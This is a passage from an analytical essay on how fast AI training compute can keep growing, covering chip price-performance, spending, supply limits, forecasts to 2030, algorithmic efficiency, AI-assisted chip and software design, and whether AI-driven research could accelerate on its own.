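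Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes. The logarithm of 1.49 is 0.173 and that of 5 is 0.699, so better chips account for 25% of the growth and spending for nearly all the rest. Over six years at these rates, better chips would raise training compute 11-fold and bigger budgets about 1,800-fold.

The periods don't match, though. The 1.49 figure covers only three years and depends heavily on the arrival of Blackwell chips. If price-performance grew 30% to 40% a year over the whole period since 2020, as longer studies of GPUs suggest, the share falls to between 16% and 21%. The cost figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that training costs were growing only 2.5-fold a year and training compute 4- to 5-fold. Operations per dollar would then have to grow 1.6- to 2-fold a year, faster than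 any long-run estimate for chips.

"Cost" here means a share of the chips' purchase price for the time the run occupies them, so a longer run counts as more spending. A finer breakdown separates the two:

training compute = price of the chips × peak operations per second per dollar × training time × utilisation

The first two growth rates in the table come from *AI in 2030*. The other two come from Epoch AI's analysis of the largest models since 2018.

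| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips in the cluster | 1.9 times | 45% |
| Price-performance | 1.3 times | 18% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 30% |
| Utilisation | 1.1 times | 7% |
| Product | 4.2 times | 100% |

The product agrees almost exactly with the 4.17-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured for those models. The close match is partly luck, because only 22 models had utilisation figures and the training-time factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.37 to 1.71.

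Epoch AI's own analysis splits the growth by number of chips (1.69 times a year) and speed per chip (1.41 times a year) instead of by price, and attributes about 27% of it to faster chips. But faster chips also cost more, so this figure overstates the improvement in value for money. All these methods put the contribution of better chips between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the growth.

These shares don't measure what would have happened without better chips. Usage has grown faster than the price of computation has fallen, so total spending keeps rising, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. If chips had not improved since 2020, a training run of today's size would cost about 11 times as much, and most developers would surely have trained a smaller model instead. Better chips therefore probably caused some of the growth in spending.

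The figures also cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, note that before that run, companies use a lot of computation on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A company's total use of computing can therefore grow faster or slower than the amount used in its largest run.

### What happens when budgets stop growing

Training time, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year, will probably stop growing first. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

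Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) derives almost the same rate from the size of training systems. The speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic, and the costs include servers, networking and buildings.

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4: about 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not estimated |
| 2024 | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5: about 100,000 H100 chips each | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
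| 2026 | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas: 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | not estimated | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest training system grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, price-performance grew 1.42-fold a year and cost grew 2.35-fold a year. Nesov extended the cost trend and judged a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible", but thought that nobody would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, the speed of training systems can grow only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4-fold a year.

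From 2022 to 2028 the largest system would have become about 2,000 times as fast. The table shows how long a developer with a flat budget would need to repeat that gain.

| Growth in price-performance | Years to repeat the 2,000-fold gain | Gain in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times a year | 42 | 6-fold |
| 1.4 times a year (Nesov) | about 22 | 29-fold |
| 1.49 times a year (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 19 | 54-fold |

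Once budgets stop growing, a developer that had just gained a factor of 2,000 in computing in six years would wait two decades for the next such gain, until about 2050, if price-performance grew 49% a year. At only 20% a year, the wait would be four decades, until about 2070. The difference between the two rates hardly matters while budgets are more than doubling every year.

### Replies to the calculation

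One reply is that sellers' margins would shrink once demand for chips stopped growing. Nesov estimates that eliminating margins could cut the total cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would bring the second 2,000-fold gain 2.8 years sooner. That may be too optimistic, since a later comment on the essay puts Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a whole datacenter, and removing it would save less than a year. If competition cuts margins before budgets flatten, the gain would come before 2029, while growth is still fast, and the later slowdown would look even sharper.

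Another commenter starts from chip production instead of money. The size of a training run is the performance of each square millimetre of silicon, times the area of AI chips produced, times the share of those chips used for the run, times the length of the run. The commenter expected the first three factors to grow 1.35-, 1.65- and 1.5-fold a year for the next few years, or about 3.3-fold combined. After that, the share used for one run would stop growing, but expanding factories would still raise production 1.3-fold a year. With performance growing 1.2-fold, training systems would grow 1.56-fold a year.

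Nesov replies that a larger supply of wafers doesn't make a training system affordable if each wafer costs as much as before. But he accepts a similar growth rate because he expects the largest companies to get richer. During the dot-com boom, the largest investment projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend around $80 billion in one year. A similar rise after 2028 would let budgets grow about 10% a year. Together with 1.4-fold annual growth in price-performance, that brings the second 2,000-fold gain forward to about 2045. Nesov thinks growth would be uneven, with a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

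Price-performance growth might also fall below 1.4 if spending on AI chips levelled off. Chip designers pay for research out of their sales, so research budgets might level off too, and chip makers have needed ever more researchers to keep density growing. Price-performance would then grow more slowly just when developers had come to depend on it. Nesov replies that semiconductor research takes many years to improve chips, so the spending of the 2020s could still be producing improvements well into the 2030s. That seems plausible for the first few years of a flat budget but not for all 22.

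A slowdown in computing growth would also very likely take time to affect AI progress. Developers need time to learn how to use a much bigger system, and researchers run out of ideas to test on existing hardware only gradually. One commenter guesses that if growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, people would notice slower AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

### Growth in the world's total AI computing

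The largest training run can grow faster than the world's total AI computing capacity because it uses only a small part of it, about 2.5% in 2025 according to *AI in 2030*. Sales of AI chips, measured by the computing power sold each quarter, grew about 6-fold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026.

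Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in total computing power sold than of the growth in the largest training runs. Hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, have been increasing their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) by about 70% a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance gives 2.5, which matches the observed growth in computing power sold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for about 44% of that growth.

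Leading developers' computing has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Its stock therefore grew roughly 4-fold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. OpenAI still used only 10% to 15% of the AI computing in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies and to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements and running openly available models.

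This leaves room to grow for only a few years. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

To keep up 4-fold growth at that point, the whole industry would have to increase its capital spending about 2.7-fold every year, even with price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. AI investment of $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of the world's economic output, so spending could grow this fast only if AI were making the whole economy grow much faster.

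If capital spending went flat instead, total computing power would still increase for years, because buyers would add new chips to the ones they already had. If the computing power sold each year had been growing 2.5-fold annually before spending went flat, price-performance kept growing 1.49-fold a year, and nobody retired old chips, the world's stock of computing power would grow about 89% in the first year and 70% in the second. Annual growth would then slow towards 49%. Developers could use the growing stock for larger runs if they were willing to commit more of it to each run.

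### What limits production

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: logic dies to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the dies and memory on a single base. The main packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS.

In 2025, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than logic did. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, whereas more packaging or memory required new production lines. Spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $20 billion of that $30 billion increase to high-bandwidth memory.

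Logic will probably become a more serious limit over the next few years, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* also expects. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each square millimetre of silicon improves 1.35-fold, AI needs about 1.85 times as much silicon every year. AI used 12% of advanced capacity in 2025. At that growth rate, it would need half of 2025's capacity in a little over two years and all of it in about three and a half. New factories will push those dates back, but AI companies can't keep growing for long by outbidding other buyers.

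In October 2026 TSMC's management told investors that demand for AI chips was still far above what it could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 and its second Arizona factory to start production in the third quarter of that year. TSMC is also adding a 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which should start in the first half of 2028. Packaging demand remains strong, but TSMC has promised enough CoWoS capacity and faces competition from Intel's version, so packaging may be getting easier to buy. Given the steep rise in memory prices, memory and advanced logic look like the tightest limits on chip supply at the moment, although nobody outside the companies can measure this.

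TSMC also has reasons to be cautious. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, less than a tenth of the nearly $700 billion the hyperscalers expect to spend. A factory takes years to build and recovers its cost only if customers keep ordering. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warns that any slowdown by the biggest buyers would quickly affect chip makers, whether because of funding costs or because AI companies deliberately paced their development.

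Electricity has not stopped growth so far. OpenAI's datacenters had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that builders can finish a gigawatt site in about two years, and that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

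Supplying the electricity gets harder as single projects grow. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants produce, and says that more than a few gigawatts might be impossible to arrange by then. Developers can reduce the problem by spreading a run over several sites and by adding off-grid power from gas turbines or from solar panels with batteries. Anthropic already spreads its construction over several sites. Its partner Fluidstack is leasing 1.43 gigawatts across five sites, because land with permits and a large power connection is scarce and because several developers can build at once.

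Construction times may slow growth even if each obstacle has a solution. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long a developer must wait at different levels of investment.

| Investment in computing | What the developer has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | about 6 months |
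| About $3 billion | Build a datacenter | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large datacenter or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Have an existing chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, so investors who want to see how much one generation of systems earns before they pay for the next have to wait longer each time. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for the value of OpenAI's computing, some company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

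### Forecasts for 2030

The 2035 estimate forecasts slower growth. *AI in 2030*, published by the same organisation in the same year, is more optimistic. It assumes that the 4- to 5-fold annual growth seen since 2010 will continue unless something clearly prevents it, and finds no limit on chips, electricity or data that must stop it before 2030. At that rate, the largest training run would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The report lists loss of investor confidence, tighter regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030 if chip production were the only limit, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰.

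Others expect a slowdown sooner. In a 2026 discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Nesov puts the turning point between 2027 and 2029. Such forecasts have been early before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once argued that AI researchers would have to rely less on increasing compute, and that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower compute growth. Training compute kept growing about 5-fold a year because companies were willing to pay far more than most people expected.

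The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the optimists about the next year or two. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent the year before. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the 2.2-fold rate from which the lead-time forecast started.

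Revenue has grown quickly enough to make those plans look less reckless. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. *AI in 2030* assumed that developers' revenue would triple each year. At that rate, these two companies alone would bring in more than $200 billion a year by mid-2027. Nesov suggested that an AI company's revenue might level off at around $100 billion a year if its models didn't improve much. That limit now looks rather low, or at least much closer than it did in 2025.

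Investors have also committed money sooner than the lead-time forecast assumed. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was still under $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme, much of which lenders had arranged before revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for the five datacenter sites. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

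That conclusion depends a good deal on the suppliers. Google's partner Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders asked for 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Google guarantees part of the rent on the datacenters. Google and Broadcom both profit from selling TPUs, so a fall in demand would cut their income just as they had to pay out on their guarantees. The arrangement shows that AI companies can borrow a lot during a boom, but it is weak evidence of how much they could borrow after a bad year.

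Other figures suggest that spending can't keep rising at this rate until 2030. Capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further increases will depend more on borrowing. If worldwide AI investment reached $1 trillion in 2027 and kept growing 70% a year, it would be almost $5 trillion in 2030. To repay that, AI would have to bring in several trillion dollars a year, far more than it does today.

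Announced construction also falls short of Nesov's fast trend. His 2028 system would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, one of the largest under construction, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Matching Nesov's system would take about four sites of that size working together, and it's unclear whether any developer will devote that much hardware to a single training run.

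The forecasts differ less for 2030 than for the years after it. A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP is about 200 times the size of the one that produced Grok 4 in 2025, so developers could reach it by the start of 2030 with growth of about 3.2-fold a year, well below the recent trend. Under Nesov's slowdown, a $140 billion system would train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, and two more years of 1.4-fold annual growth would bring that to about 10²⁹. By 2035, continued 4-fold annual growth would give a run about 190 times as large as Nesov's, which only an AI industry earning trillions of dollars a year could pay for.

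## Whether better software and AI-designed chips can make up for slower hardware

If budgets stop growing around 2030, developers will depend on better chips and software for further progress. The most common estimate is that training methods improve about 3-fold a year, while the price-performance of chips improves 1.2- to 1.5-fold. At that rate, slower hardware progress would set developers back fairly little. But the estimate is uncertain, and much of the improvement in training methods may depend on ever larger computers. AI also does a growing share of the research that improves software and chips. It can speed up software much more directly, because every new chip still has to be manufactured.

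### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how few operations a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers mostly estimate its growth by collecting models from different years, working out how much each should have gained from extra training compute, and crediting the rest of the improvement to better methods. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year.

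Repeating an old result gives a more concrete estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from 2026, describes nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The essay tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code better suited to the chips, and 8 to better training text. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The essay's author claims no expertise in training language models, so the split is only a rough guide.

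*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold for large ones when later stages of training are included. The range is wide partly because developers have published little about training compute since 2024, so outsiders don't know how much of the improvement in models comes from compute. The estimates also vary because later training can give a model abilities, such as long reasoning, that older measures miss.

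Some high estimates may also count the same gain twice. In the forum essay's example, a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, they might report a 1.5-fold software gain. But anyone who counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation has already included that gain.

The table shows how much software could compensate for slower hardware if a developer's budget is flat and software gains simply multiply hardware gains. It gives the time needed to get 2,000 times as much effective computing (operations adjusted for algorithmic efficiency), which is about the gain in raw speed that Nesov projected for the largest training systems between 2022 and 2028.

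| Software improvement per year | Hardware improves 1.2-fold a year | Hardware improves 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 years | 19 years |
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 3 years |

If software improves 3-fold a year, the slower hardware adds less than a year instead of 23 years. Software would have to improve 3.75-fold a year to make up the whole difference. All of this assumes that software keeps improving at the same rate when hardware slows.

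### The price of a fixed level of ability

The prices users pay reflect both software and hardware progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. It excludes models that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025.

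On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold a year. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it was based on 13 data points and was consistent with no fall.

Part of this came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the running cost. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year. They divided this by 1.43 to adjust for cheaper hardware, and attribute the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to software. The hardware study they cite reports that performance per dollar rises about 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.5-fold, but the difference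 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

The choice of models matters much more. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Costs also fell much faster for high scores (31-fold a year) than for low ones (1.7-fold). But the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and wrote longer answers.

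*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a slower fall in prices, using the kind of quality-adjusted index that statisticians use for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Sellers hardly changed the prices of existing models. The index fell because better models arrived at similar prices, and half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

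Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year would alone cut costs by about a third, so if sellers passed on that saving, software would account for little of the 40% fall. However, the two studies describe different buyers, since the 5- to 10-fold fall applies to someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers models of every quality.

Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. This is weak evidence that prices have stopped falling, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 that Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include too few of the cheapest models to test that estimate.

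### Gains that appear only at large scale

The residual method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation on a small training run as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. An earlier residual estimate implied that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over that period. In the small models, all the innovations combined made training only 8 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains suggested a factor of 22.

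Much of the missing gain seems to come from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, a change whose benefit grows with scale. The LSTM, the standard language model until 2017, reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which underlies today's models, relates the tokens of a text to each other directly. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

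Between those two measurements, the researchers only set a harder target and changed neither method. But as developers trained bigger models each year, the widening gap would have shown up in a residual estimate as continuing algorithmic progress.

The other such change was the Chinchilla law, which corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to train on too little text for the size of their models. The error wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct only a 3,360-fold gain, well short of 22,000-fold, and they attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. The 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters.

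If they are right, slower growth in computing leaves developers with fewer operations and stops them from gaining more from the methods they already have. The fall in prices may also depend on large training runs. The forum essay argues that cheap models have improved mainly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a bigger one. If so, small models can keep improving only while someone pays to train better large ones.

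However, Cunningham and colleagues reasonably point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work better with a fixed amount of it. Nobody knows how many they would find, because AI developers have not yet been through such a period.

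### Whether research labour can replace computing

Researchers also need computing power to find better methods, because an idea that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that experiments and other unreleased work took the rest. If chips improve more slowly, a company could try to compensate by using more researchers, human or AI, to choose experiments more carefully.

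The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use 100 times as much computing per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only about three times as much, because computing is a poor replacement for people.

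The effect of making one input abundant depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The table assumes that computing and labour start out equally important, and that AI multiplies research labour while the computing for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
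| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 266 times | about 250,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs, but with an elasticity of 2 it eventually grows in proportion to their number.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research computing by the number of operations, they got 2.58, which would make labour a good replacement for computing. They got −0.10 when they instead measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from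 zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. There were only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish how much compute goes into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same in every year of their data, so the near-zero estimate can't come from companies changing how many they ran. The assumed ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute.

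Still, there is some evidence against the high estimate. If a plain count of operations were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The low estimate's weakness is that it assumes AI systems doing research would be no better than people at predicting the results of a large training run from a small one. If they could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many with the same computing power.

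Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each research team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Until someone runs such a study, it seems unwise to count on AI researchers to make up for a lack of chips.

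### What AI has done for code and chips

AI has already improved some of the software that runs on chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write many versions of a program and keeps those that score best in automatic tests. Training Google's Gemini models relies on kernels, which are low-level programs for operations such as matrix multiplication. In 2025 AlphaEvolve sped up one of these kernels by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

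AI is well suited to optimizing kernels because a computer can quickly check whether a new version is correct and faster. But the possible gain is limited. A kernel that runs at half of a chip's peak can at most double in speed, and if it accounts for a tenth of the running time, even an infinitely fast version would save only that tenth. Easy improvements can therefore cause a burst of progress that ends once the parts AI hasn't sped up take most of the running time.

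AI's effect on software research as a whole is harder to measure. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about 4 times as productive. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

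Chip designers use AI too. One of their slower jobs is layout, deciding where to put a chip's memory blocks and circuits so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could take under six hours to produce a layout at least as good as human engineers' layouts. The network placed memory blocks one at a time and learned from a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Google has used the method for several generations of its TPUs.

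Other specialists disputed the comparison. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's published code against simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Simulated annealing generally did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who has worked for a company that sells layout software, objected that Google's network had started from positions supplied by a commercial tool.

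Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had skipped a central step of the method, training the network on other chips first, and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand, with an addendum. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Google's strongest claims are based on TPU designs that are secret. Even by Google's account, the wires in the network's layouts are only a few per cent shorter than in its engineers' layouts, so the main benefit is saved time.

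Nvidia has reported less controversial results for smaller circuits. In 2022 it said that AI had designed adders up to 25% smaller than those from standard software, at the same speed, and that the H100 contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Dally said that year that AI could also do most of the work of adapting Nvidia's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process. This work had taken about ten people most of a year. With AI it took a few days on a couple of GPUs, although engineers still had to finish some of the circuits. These savings are useful, but smaller adders improve a chip's price-performance only slightly when most of its energy and area go to memory, wiring and control.

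### Why factories respond more slowly than designs

A company can use a better design program immediately, but to benefit from the resulting chip, it has to make masks, send wafers through hundreds of manufacturing steps over several months, and test the result. If the test reveals a serious error, the company has to repeat much of that process.

Suppose a company takes 15 months to design a new chip and 9 months to manufacture and test it. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the whole job would take 10.5 months instead of 24, so the company could release chips about 2.3 times as often. But each chip would probably improve less on the last one, unless the manufacturing process had improved in the meantime.

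Improving the manufacturing process takes even longer. A new advanced factory takes four to five years to build, and the lithography machines inside it contain over 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers, who would also have to expand. Even with better planning, AI can't build a chemical plant in a few weeks without robots and factories that don't exist yet.

The outcome also depends on how easily thinking can replace physical inputs such as equipment, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research as a mixture of the two and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, the share of American research spending that goes to labour. A thousandfold increase in thinking alone then raises research effort about 126-fold. This assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so a lack of equipment never sets a ceiling. With an elasticity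 of 0.5 and the same weights, research effort would rise only 3.3-fold. The lower figure looks more realistic for a new manufacturing process, since engineers can't find out whether it works without running wafers through machines.

### Could the improvement sustain itself?

In a 1996 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the researchers who make computers faster were programs running on those computers. Suppose they need two years of work to double computing speed. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. In this simple model, speed becomes infinite after four years.

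*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that growth of this kind is very unlikely to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of its arguments is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Drug companies got over 40 new medicines approved per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, whoever is working on it.

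Later modellers accept this and ask whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Judging by the long decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, the research needed to double chip density has grown by about 15% with each doubling. In Yudkowsky's example, researchers double in speed each time, which easily outpaces that growth. Diminishing returns of this size would lengthen the whole process from four years to 4.7 but would not stop it.

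Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is much stronger, at least for hardware. Faster chips require mines, factories, equipment and electricity, and one slow step can hold up everything else. If each doubling in Yudkowsky's example also took at least a year of building and manufacturing, speed could double at most once a year. That would still be much faster than today's progress, but the time between doublings could not keep shrinking toward zero.

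Thorstad also argues that extra computing power improves performance only a little. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The argument also relies on roughly linear gains in chess and weather forecasting, but whether those gains count as slow depends on the scale used to measure them, such as Elo ratings in chess. For AI self-improvement, the relevant scale is how much a more capable AI speeds up research.

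Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computing or human staff, an extreme version of a hardware slowdown. They measure progress with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. On those figures, AI progress could keep accelerating on its own only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

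The actual gain seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity rose about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is strengthening as newer models contribute more to research.

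That conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency has grown 10-fold a year, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback may already be self-sustaining. If efficiency has grown only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises above 40%. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also weaken the feedback, however capable the AI researchers were.

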